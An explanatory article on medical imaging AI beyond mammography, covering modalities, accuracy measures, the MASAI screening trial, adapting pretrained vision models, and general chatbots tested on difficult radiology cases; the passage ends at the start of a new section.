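# AI for medical imaging beyond mammography: extending vision models to new diagnostic tasks, and the validation they need

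## What imaging AI does and how its performance is measured

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, scans and other images of the body to find, describe or measure disease, or to sort patients by urgency. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of example images instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many newer ones start from a foundation model, which is pretrained on large, varied data so that developers can adapt it to many tasks.

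The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorized for sale. The first radiology entry, a program that looks for cancer on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), dates from 1998, but most of the growth is recent. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 18 authorizations in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Of the 1,614 authorizations listed by June 2026, 1,230 were in radiology and 10 each were in pathology and ophthalmology. These counts don't measure how many hospitals use the software, because an authorization only permits a device to be sold, and new versions of the same product are often counted again.

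Researchers have tested imaging AI most thoroughly in breast screening. Evidence on its use on chest X-rays, head scans, retinal photographs and biopsy slides is more limited and harder to collect, partly because of the images themselves.

### Images as data

A modality is a way of making medical images. In a chest X-ray, rays pass through the body onto a detector, so the ribs, heart and lungs overlap in one flat picture. CT (computed tomography) takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer uses them to build a stack of cross-sections, or slices. MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) builds similar stacks from radio signals that hydrogen atoms give off in a strong magnetic field. PET (positron emission tomography) shows where an injected radioactive tracer collects. Ultrasound produces moving pictures that depend heavily on how the operator holds the probe.

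Eye clinics use flat photographs of the retina and optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the retina's layers in cross-section. Photographs are the main image type in the 82 studies of diabetic eye disease in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue on slides, and a digital scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels.

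Three-dimensional scans are harder to handle than flat images. A chest CT cut into 1-millimetre slices contains around 300 images, and a small tumour may appear in five of them. Slice thickness also affects how visible a nodule is. A 4-millimetre nodule spans about four 1-millimetre slices, but it can sit entirely inside one 5-millimetre slice, where it looks fainter because the scanner averages it with the surrounding lung.

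Scans also vary with the use of contrast agents, liquids that make blood vessels and some tissues stand out. They usually contain iodine for CT or gadolinium for MRI. A clot in a lung artery shows up as a dark gap in bright blood, but it is nearly invisible without contrast. Timing also matters, because some liver tumours stand out half a minute after the injection and blend into the liver soon afterwards.

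The machine also affects the image. CT has a fixed scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, but ordinary MRI has no such scale, so the same tissue can produce different numbers on two MRI scanners. Even a single CT scan can produce different images, depending on the reconstruction, the calculation that turns raw measurements into a picture. Staff may choose a sharp version for bone and a smooth one for soft tissue. Images of pathology slides vary with the scanner and the stain, as the review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* notes.

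AI now contributes to this variation. Of the FDA authorizations that Alshahrani counted, 399, or about a quarter, fall under the codes for imaging equipment such as CT, MRI and ultrasound machines. In these machines, AI typically helps with reconstruction, noise reduction, patient positioning or measurement. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, describes tools that lower the radiation dose and then clean up the image. A diagnostic model may therefore receive an image that another model has already altered, and a scanner upgrade can change its input even if the diagnostic model stays the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

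### The jobs software can do

The US medical device rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) distinguish between the tasks of imaging AI more clearly than many research papers do.

Triage software moves suspected urgent scans up the reading list and leaves the diagnosis to a clinician. Bleeding in the head and clots in the lungs are common targets. Under the US definition, the software may not mark a location on the image or remove a case from the queue, so every scan still gets its normal reading. If the software misses an urgent scan, the patient waits as long as they would have without it, provided that nobody takes the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

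Doctors can rely on AI labelled "triage" to quite different degrees. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a chest X-ray programme that a Singapore clinic started in January 2025. Scans that the AI flagged as abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. If the AI called a scan normal, the family doctor could look at the image and act before the radiologist's report arrived, usually by the next day. Radiologists still reported every scan, but some patients could go home based on the AI result and a family doctor's quick look at the image. The doctors also saw a heat map of suspicious areas, which the US definition of triage rules out.

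Detection software marks places that may be abnormal, and the clinician decides what they are. Diagnostic software characterises a lesion that has already been found, for example by rating how suspicious it is for cancer. Some products do both, such as those that find and describe fractures. Segmentation software traces the border of an organ or tumour. Measurement software turns an outline or a set of landmarks into a number, such as a tumour's volume or the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

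Report drafting is newer. Aidoc is developing a tool to write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The FDA gave the tool a breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with the agency and priority in review but does not allow the company to sell it. Harrison.ai announced in November that its drafting software had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

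*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* shows how AI can draft reports for a ward's daily workload. The system drafts a report from the image and a basic patient history. A radiologist then pastes the draft into the hospital's reporting software, which takes about three seconds, and edits it. A draft can omit a finding, include a false one or place one on the wrong side of the body, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of its quality.

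The last job is reading images without a clinician. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British proposal from April 2026, would let software classify and report a chest X-ray as normal with no human input, though the doctor who ordered it could still ask for a radiologist's opinion. The proposal responds to a shortage of radiologists. The UK has about 30% fewer than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. This job needs the strongest evidence because no one would routinely recheck the X-rays for abnormalities the software missed.

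### Measures of performance

Every measure of accuracy compares the software's output with a reference standard, the best available evidence of the true diagnosis. For cancer, this is usually a biopsy. Doctors do not biopsy people whose scans look normal, so confirming a normal result means following the person to see whether cancer appears. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled the research on breast screening and required tissue confirmation of cancers and at least 12 months of cancer-free follow-up for negative examinations.

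Many other tasks have no reference standard that firm, so researchers rely instead on a panel of experts or the original radiologist's report. A model trained on reports and then tested against them can score perfectly by repeating the radiologists' mistakes.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. Most models produce a score, and the developer or hospital picks the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

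AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing products that score on different scales. But Ciurescu and colleagues call it a poor summary of what a screening programme needs, because it averages over thresholds that no programme would use, and two systems with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the threshold a programme would use.

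The pooled AUROC across 14 studies was high, at 0.89, but the software on its own still missed more than a quarter of the cancers in the nine studies with enough detail to calculate sensitivity. In those nine, sensitivity was 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. A new study's AUROC would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96, so a hospital cannot take the average as a forecast for its own patients.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of disease, about 20 of them should have it. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every probability leaves that ranking unchanged.

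For outlines the usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap between a predicted outline and the true one. With A as the predicted area and B as the true area,

Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and B) ÷ (area of A + area of B).

The Dice score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 points. The same small error lowers it more when the target is small. Shifting the outline of a square 4 pixels wide sideways by one pixel reduces the score from 1 to 0.75, but the same shift on a square 40 pixels wide reduces it only to 0.975. Dice scores for a large organ and a small tumour are therefore not comparable.

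None of these figures answers the question a doctor has when the software flags a scan: how likely is it that this patient has the disease? That depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease to begin with. The share of positive results that are right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Take software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients.

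| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 50% | 8.3% |

The software is the same in both columns. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the reported prevalence of abnormalities on chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. At a prevalence of 20%, the software's positive results would be correct 69% of the time. Test sets are often built so that half the patients are ill, because this is a cheap way to gather enough disease cases, and in such a set the figure would be 90%. These figures are generous because they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across clinics, which may not be true if one clinic sees earlier and fainter disease.

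When a disease is rare, a high share of correct negative results is weak evidence that the software detects it well. At 1% prevalence, only one of the software's 892 negative results is wrong, but a program that called every scan normal would be right 99% of the time.

### Why mammography is the yardstick

Screening mammography suits this kind of measurement unusually well. The examination is standardized, normally with two views of each breast, and its main purpose is to decide whether the woman might have breast cancer and should come back for more tests. Cancer registries and repeat screening rounds reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Large randomized trials have also tested screening itself. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) cites decades of trial data supporting a fall in breast cancer deaths. Ciurescu and colleagues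 cite reviews that put the reduction at roughly 20–40% among invited women, though its size remains in dispute. AI researchers therefore do not have to establish from scratch that finding these cancers earlier is valuable.

The leading trial of AI in this setting is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious findings and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

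AI reading met the study's target of being no more than 20% worse. The result does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a modest increase. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier MASAI analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, AI reading found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% less reading work.

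These figures imply about 6 cancers found and 15 false alarms per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with nearly 100 false alarms at the 90% specificity of the worked example. MASAI did not measure deaths, and it covered one country's programme. The UK has begun recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

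Other imaging tasks usually lack several of these conditions at once. A chest X-ray can show dozens of unrelated problems, and doctors order it for reasons ranging from a routine check to a stabbing. CT and MRI protocols differ between hospitals. No registry records each missed fracture or small lung clot, and a patient who gets worse may go to a different hospital. For many findings, no trial has shown that earlier detection helps. Partial exceptions include screening for diabetic eye disease, which uses a fairly standard photograph to answer one main question, and CT screening for lung cancer, which large randomized trials support, though they tested the scan and not the AI.

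*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 173 AI products with the CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. By March 2023, a third of them had no peer-reviewed evidence. Of the 421 papers published since an earlier survey in 2020, 16% were prospective, meaning the study was planned before the data were collected, and 34% used images from more than one manufacturer's machines. MASAI's results came after the survey closed, but Antonissen and colleagues noted that prospective evidence of that quality was still concentrated in breast imaging.

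Antonissen and colleagues also graded the papers on a six-level scale that runs from technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy, through effects on diagnosis and treatment, to patient outcomes and costs to society. Tests on difficult cases, tests at other hospitals and audits across patient groups mostly evaluate the software alone, at the lower levels. Reader studies also involve clinicians, and randomized trials and studies of routine use can measure patient outcomes.

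## How pretrained vision models are adapted to new scans and diseases

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into an answer. According to *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026), developers of approved radiology software typically started from random weights and trained the network for one task, on scans that experts had labelled. With this approach, every new disease needs another large set of labels. Pretraining moves much of the learning to an earlier stage that needs few or no expert labels.

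### Starting from everyday photographs

The older practice starts with a network trained to name objects in everyday photographs, usually from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The developer replaces the last layer, which names the objects, with one that has an output for each disease, then continues training on labelled scans. The remaining layers already respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which are found in both photographs and scans. The network takes three colour channels as input, but most scans are greyscale, so developers copy the scan into all three channels or fill them with three neighbouring slices.

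Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*, found that methods based on 2D image networks had won every contest in classifying 3D scans over the previous five years. Networks built for 3D scans usually start from random weights, because few pretrained ones exist, and they tend to memorise the training cases when the dataset is small.

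Naming photographs is a narrow training task because each picture gets only one label from a fixed list, whereas a chest CT can contain a dozen findings. Hospitals also hold far more scans than anyone has labelled. Self-supervised learning can use the unlabelled scans because it creates the training task from the images themselves.

*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 peer-reviewed studies of foundation models trained only on images. Self-supervised learning was used in 48 of the studies. Of those 48, 19 hid parts of the image, six used contrastive learning, three used self-distillation and nine combined several methods.

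### Pretraining objectives

Most of these models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches that are each 16 pixels wide. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using information from the others. An extra list, the class token, summarizes the whole image. The part of the network that does this is called the encoder, and the numbers it produces are called features.

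**Masked autoencoding** hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, set out the procedure for photographs. The training program removes 75% of the patches at random, and the encoder processes the remaining quarter. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoded patches plus a placeholder for each missing one, and predicts the missing pixels. Training reduces the loss, which here is the mean squared error over the n pixels in the hidden patches:

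loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted pixel − true pixel)²

The developer then discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

So much of the image is hidden because, if only a few patches were missing, the network could fill each gap by extending the lines and textures around it, without learning what the object was. When He and colleagues raised the hidden share towards 75%, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the frozen features rose from 54.6% to 73.5%.

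The same method works on three-dimensional scans, with cubes in place of squares. Harsy and colleagues trained their transformer on blocks of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Each block divides into 13,824 cubes 8 voxels wide, and hiding 80% of them leaves about 2,765 visible. A weakness for diagnosis is that masked training teaches normal anatomy more directly than it teaches small lesions. A nodule 6 voxels across fills about 113 of the block's 7 million voxels, so reconstructing it badly hardly changes the loss.

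**Contrastive learning** trains the encoder to recognise that two altered copies of an image belong together. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made the copies by cropping each photograph at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder should give the two copies similar features and give other images different ones. The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. For one matching pair and K non-matching images, in the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses, it is

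loss = −log { exp(s₀/τ) ÷ [exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)] }

Here s₀ is the similarity between the features of the matching pair, and s₁ to s_K are the similarities to the non-matching images. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right match out of all the candidates.

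The temperature, τ, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the model's probabilities. Suppose the matching pair has a similarity of 0.8 and each of three non-matching images has 0.6. With τ = 1, the model gives the right match a probability of 29%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and the loss is 1.24. With τ = 0.1, the probability is 71% and the loss is 0.34.

The non-matching images for each pair come from the rest of the training batch, so a batch of 8,192 photographs, with two crops of each, supplies 16,382. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, which lets the network match them without learning what they show. A feature that gives the right answer in training for the wrong reason is called a shortcut, and distorting the colours removes this one.

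Medical images need different distortions. Brightness on CT reflects how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, and an encoder trained to ignore it may be less able to distinguish a fluid-filled cyst from a solid tumour. The training loss also treats two healthy chest scans from different patients as a mismatch, even if a radiologist would describe them in the same words.

**Self-distillation** dispenses with non-matching images. In the method called DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced, two networks of the same design look at different crops of one image. The "teacher" receives only large crops, while the "student" receives large and small ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over K categories that nobody has defined in advance, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher:

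loss = −Σ P_teacher(k) × log P_student(k), summed over the K categories

To match the teacher, the student has to infer from a small piece what the larger view contains. The teacher is not trained directly. After each step, its weights become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1, so the teacher is a slow-moving average of the student's past weights. Training failed when Caron and colleagues copied the student's weights into the teacher at each step.

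The two networks could also agree perfectly by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops one category from dominating, and by using a low temperature, which stops the teacher from spreading its probability evenly over all categories. The trained networks could trace the outlines of objects that nobody had labelled, which explains much of the interest in using DINO and its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, to outline organs and tumours.

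**Matching images to reports** uses the text radiologists have already written. One encoder processes the scan and another the report. The InfoNCE loss applies as before, with a scan and its own report as the matching pair and other patients' reports as the mismatches. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) made this approach popular for photographs and captions, and CT-CLIP applies it to chest CT. The model learns features that reflect what radiologists write about, but it captures little about findings that reports seldom mention, because those findings do little to help it match a scan to its report.

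Harsy and colleagues compared three of these objectives (masked autoencoding, DINOv2 and contrastive learning) on about 630,000 public scans. Separate teams developed the methods, each with the same computing budget. Masked autoencoding did best on the nine development tasks, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison on their full collection. They note that masked training can produce features that are harder for a simple classifier to separate than contrastive ones, and that the gap closes once the encoder is fine-tuned. The best objective therefore depends partly on how a developer plans to adapt the model.

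### Adapting a model to one task

The method that needs the least computation leaves the encoder frozen. The developer runs each labelled scan through the encoder once, saves the features and trains a linear classifier on them, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With 1,024 features, the classifier learns 1,025 numbers per disease, including a constant, and a few dozen cases may be enough to start. But it can only reweight the features the encoder provides. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for a faint bleed and normal brain tissue, no weighting will separate them. Liu and colleagues argue that many findings are too subtle for frozen features. In their tests, the average AUROC of one medical encoder rose from 0.785 to 0.894 when they adapted its inner layers too.

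Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. To trace organs and tumours, Harsy and colleagues transferred only the encoder and attached a decoder with random weights. They gradually increased the size of the training steps over the first 15% of training, then reduced it. Large steps at the start could let the untrained decoder's early errors overwrite useful features in the encoder. Full or partial fine-tuning was the most common method in the review by Vergara-Richart and colleagues, used in 45 of the 67 studies. Full fine-tuning produces a complete copy of the model for every task, and it can overfit when a disease is rare. One of Liu and colleagues' datasets had only 104 bowel injuries among 4,679 scans.

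Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies in between. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models, on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to each layer. A layer multiplies its input x by a large grid of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin grids, A and B, whose product it adds:

output = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

The rank, r, is the width of the thin grids, and α is a constant that scales the update. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, full fine-tuning would train 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 weights, for a total of 16,384, or 1.6% as many. A compresses the 1,024 inputs to eight numbers, and B maps those eight numbers to the 1,024 outputs. The update can therefore change the layer's output in only eight independent directions, which limits both what it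 can learn and how badly it can overfit.

B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. Once training ends, the developer can add BA to W and run a model of the original size at the original speed. Adapters, a related technique, instead insert small new layers, which add a little computing time to every scan.

Liu and colleagues used rank 8 on a DINOv3 encoder with about 300 million weights and trained 1.2 million weights per task, including the parts that combine slices and produce the diagnosis. At four bytes per weight, each disease adds about 5 megabytes to a shared encoder of 1.2 gigabytes. A hospital could in principle run dozens of tasks from one encoder, but any flaw in the encoder would affect all of them.

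Models trained on reports allow a fourth method, zero-shot use, which needs no labelled scans for the new task. The user writes descriptions such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "no pleural effusion", and the text encoder turns each into features. The software picks the description whose features are closest to the scan's. If the similarities are 0.30 for effusion and 0.26 for no effusion, and the temperature is 0.05, the model outputs a 69% probability of effusion. A small change in wording can shift a margin this narrow, and the procedure does not ensure that the 69% is well calibrated. Zero-shot use suits searches and first experiments, but choosing a threshold for patient care still requires labelled cases.

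Developers can also connect an image encoder to a language model that drafts reports. Harsy and colleagues froze their image encoder, trained a small module to convert its features into input for the language model, and then adapted the language model with LoRA.

### What brightness means in each modality

Adapting a model to a new disease on the same kind of scan is easier than moving it to a new kind of scan, because the same brightness can mean different things. CT numbers have a physical definition:

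CT number = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water) ÷ (μ_water − μ_air)

where μ measures how strongly a material weakens X-rays. A value near 60 suggests soft tissue on almost any CT scanner, although contrast agents and the scanner's settings shift it somewhat. MRI values, which have no fixed scale, also change with the sequence, the pattern of radio pulses that the operator selects. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted sequence and bright on a T2-weighted one, so a network that has learned to associate brightness with fluid on T2 images will go wrong on T1 images.

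Developers rescale image values before training, but a method that suits one modality can harm another. Z-score normalization subtracts an image's average and divides by its standard deviation. This makes MRI scans from different machines more comparable, but it discards the fixed scale of CT. For example, liver with a CT value of 60 becomes 1.02 in a block that is mostly lung (average −400, standard deviation 450) but 0.60 in a block of abdominal organs (average 0, standard deviation 100). Harsy and colleagues z-scored every image in their mixed collection. Merlin and VISTA3D, two CT models they used for comparison, instead map a fixed range of CT values to the interval from 0 to 1. This keeps the scale, but the method has no equivalent for ordinary MRI, whose values have no fixed scale.

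In a PET scan, an organ's brightness depends on its metabolism, the tracer dose and the time since injection. In ultrasound, the operator chooses the angle, pressure, depth and brightness, and each frame may show a different slanted slice of the body. Bone and gas also cast shadows that hide what is behind them. Many ultrasound developers therefore pretrain on ultrasound alone, and the review by Vergara-Richart and colleagues includes three such models, each pretrained on more than a million images.

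Shapes and textures transfer from everyday images to scans better than brightness does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DINOv3, which was trained on everyday images, did much worse than a medical encoder when both were frozen, but the two performed equally well after low-rank adaptation. This suggests that general visual features are useful on scans and that a small update can supply much of their medical meaning. The tests covered CT and MRI, so they don't show how well the method works on PET or ultrasound.

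### Pretraining on several modalities together

A model can be made to work across modalities by training it on all of them from the start. The liver has much the same shape on CT and MRI, and a modality with few scans may benefit from features learned on the others. Harsy and colleagues gathered 3.27 million image series and kept 2.16 million after removing corrupted files, animal scans, images with too few slices and scans that also appeared in their test sets. They left out ultrasound. MRI made up 71.7% of the final collection, CT 26.6% and PET 1.7%, or roughly 37,000 scans.

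Slice spacing also varies between these scans. A convolutional network processes an image with small windows of weights, typically 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. When slices are thick, a window that spans three of them can mix unrelated anatomy. Harsy and colleagues choose the window's shape to suit the new dataset. If the dataset needs a flat 1 × 3 × 3 window, their software averages the pretrained weights across the three slices and continues training from those averages.

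The resulting models beat earlier 3D foundation models in most of their comparisons, but Harsy and colleagues cannot tell whether mixing modalities was the reason, because they did not train a CT-only or MRI-only version for comparison. They say such a model might do better on its own modality. Of the 67 studies that Vergara-Richart and colleagues reviewed, 26 used more than one modality, 19 tested performance under a change of modality and only four tested it across scanners.

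### Carrying flat-image models into volumes

A second approach takes a model pretrained on a very large set of photographs and extends it to scans made up of stacked slices. The best-known candidate for outlining is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). *SAM+D* (2026) reports that it was trained on 11 million images and a billion outlines. The user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM traces its border. SAM can trace an object without identifying it, so it can attempt to outline a kidney without any medical training. It works less well on a tumour that fades into the surrounding tissue.

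*A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes two ways of adapting the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to medical images. MedSAM fine-tunes SAM on medical images from many modalities. Vergara-Richart and colleagues count about 1.1 million of these images, with 1.6 million outlines. SAM Adapter adds small trainable modules to the original network.

Neither step teaches the model how neighboring slices relate. When SAM is applied to a CT scan one slice at a time, it may outline an organ well on one slice and miss it on the next. *DINO-MVR* (2026) addresses this simply for a frozen DINOv3 encoder. It predicts each slice separately, averages the probabilities across neighboring slices using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of four slices, and keeps the areas where the average exceeds 0.5.

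This averaging removes isolated errors, but it can also remove small lesions. A small tumour may occupy five consecutive slices of a chest CT. If the model gives it a probability of 1 on those slices and 0 on all others, the averaged probability peaks at about 0.47 and the lesion is removed. If the lesion spans six slices, the peak is 0.54 and it is kept.

SAM 2, the successor to SAM, works on video and keeps a memory of earlier frames. Developers can treat a scan as a video, with each slice as a frame, so that they mark an organ once and the model follows it through the other slices. *Automatic Segmentation of 3D CT scans with SAM2 using a zero-shot approach* (2026) does this with all the weights frozen, so it needs no medical training data. It compares ways to prompt the model, choose which slices stay in memory and pass the outline from slice to slice. However, a lesion can begin and end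 within a few slices, while an object in a video usually stays in view for many frames.

Other groups add trainable parts that work across slices. In *DINO-Med3D*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt DINOv3 in two stages. They first train it to outline structures in medical images, giving it several neighbouring slices at a time, then freeze the encoder and insert small three-dimensional adapters. *SAM+D* adds low-rank modules for depth to any SAM-family model.

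For diagnosis, as opposed to outlining, combining the slices at the end can be enough. Liu and colleagues compute features for each slice, compare them with a learned "query" that represents the task, and average them, giving more weight to slices that are more similar to the query. Because the order of the slices doesn't affect the result, the method tolerates uneven spacing and missing slices, but it can't follow a vessel from one slice to the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why flat-image methods win classification contests while fully three-dimensional networks still win most outlining contests.

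SAM 3 accepts words or an example as a prompt in place of a click. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) tests it with the word "lesion" and with a box around a sample lesion. "Lesion" is a hard prompt for a vision model because it covers both a dark cyst in the liver and a bright patch in the brain. MedSAM3 addresses this by freezing the image and text encoders and fine-tuning the object detector on medical images paired with labels.

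### Generating one kind of scan from another

The third approach changes the image to suit the task. Some patients cannot tolerate a long MRI examination or a contrast agent, so their radiotherapy team may lack a scan it needs. In *Any-to-All MRI Synthesis*, Pu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a model that generates missing MRI sequences from the available ones. The model is for nasopharyngeal cancer, which grows behind the nose. They first used contrastive learning to give different sequences of the same anatomy similar features. They then aligned those features with text and trained a decoder to produce the requested sequence. They trained the model on 40,825 images from 13 institutions.

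A synthetic scan cannot contain information that its source lacks. A contrast agent brightens a tumour by leaking out of abnormal vessels, and an MRI taken without the agent may show little sign that those vessels are leaky. The model then fills in what usually appears in similar-looking tissue. It can replace an unusual tumour with normal anatomy, or add a tumour where healthy tissue resembles the tumours in its training data, and either error can look completely realistic.

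The standard quality scores are poor at catching such errors because they average over the whole image. Pu and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, which is a rescaled mean squared error. Suppose that, in a 224-by-224-pixel image with that ratio, the model erases a 10-by-10-pixel lesion that should differ from its surroundings by 30% of the brightness range. The lesion covers 0.2% of the image, and erasing it lowers the ratio to about 26.6 decibels. In Pu and colleagues' internal test of generating contrast-enhanced images from plain T1 images, the best and second-best methods differed by a similar amount.

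They also measured how well software could outline tumours with the help of synthetic images, which is closer to clinical use. An overlap score on known tumours can reveal erased tissue, but it does not measure how often the model adds false lesions to scans of people without cancer. Measuring this requires radiologists to compare real and synthetic scans of the same patients, lesion by lesion, and to include patients without lesions.

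One product in this area, NextMR, has reached the US market. The company MRI2CT announced its 510(k) clearance in October 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (2026). To get this clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. NextMR converts a routine MRI of the lower back into a three-dimensional picture of the bones in under a minute. Surgeons often order a CT scan to get such a picture, and the company hopes to spare patients the extra scan and its radiation.

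Converting MRI into CT-like images is difficult because the hard outer layer of bone gives off almost no signal on routine MRI, so software has to infer the bone's surface largely from the tissue around it. Hairline fractures and small bone defects are harder to predict than the overall shape of a vertebra, which is fairly regular. If the software gets one of these details wrong, a surgeon who relies on the generated image would have no CT scan to reveal the mistake.

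## General-purpose AI models tested on difficult radiology cases

Doctors and patients also upload scans to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and ask what is wrong. The developers of these chatbots trained them on text and images of every kind and did not build them as medical devices. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use of these apps for discussing difficult cases and getting a first reading.

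### Fifty hard cases

Datta and colleagues, most of them at Ashoka University in India, built their test from cases submitted by radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 cases: 24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray. Each case is an image with one clear diagnosis that a specialist can reach without the patient's history. The team kept the images private so that developers could not train on them.

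Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees each gave one diagnosis per case. Five models did the same three times each in August 2025, through their public websites. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest among the models at 30% (95% confidence interval 20% to 42%), followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

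Giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly improved its accuracy, which was 25% at the lowest reasoning setting and 26% at the highest, while the average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66. Many of the errors began with misreading the image. In one case, GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. It also described many cysts in normal kidneys, which led it to diagnose polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it listed signs of overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal.

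The trainees' overall score of 45% is uncertain because it doesn't match their scores by imaging type. Datta and colleagues report that trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which works out to 56% over the 50 cases. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 30%, which matches its reported overall score.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases in a single run through the web interface in November 2025. Three runs through the programming interface, with the model set to reason for longer, scored 59%, 52% and 60%. Whether Gemini passed the trainees depends on which of their two reported scores is correct. It did if they scored 45%, but if they scored 56%, the web run fell short and the other runs were about level with them. The gain over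 earlier models is much clearer, because the best web score on these cases rose from 30% to 51% in about three months.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

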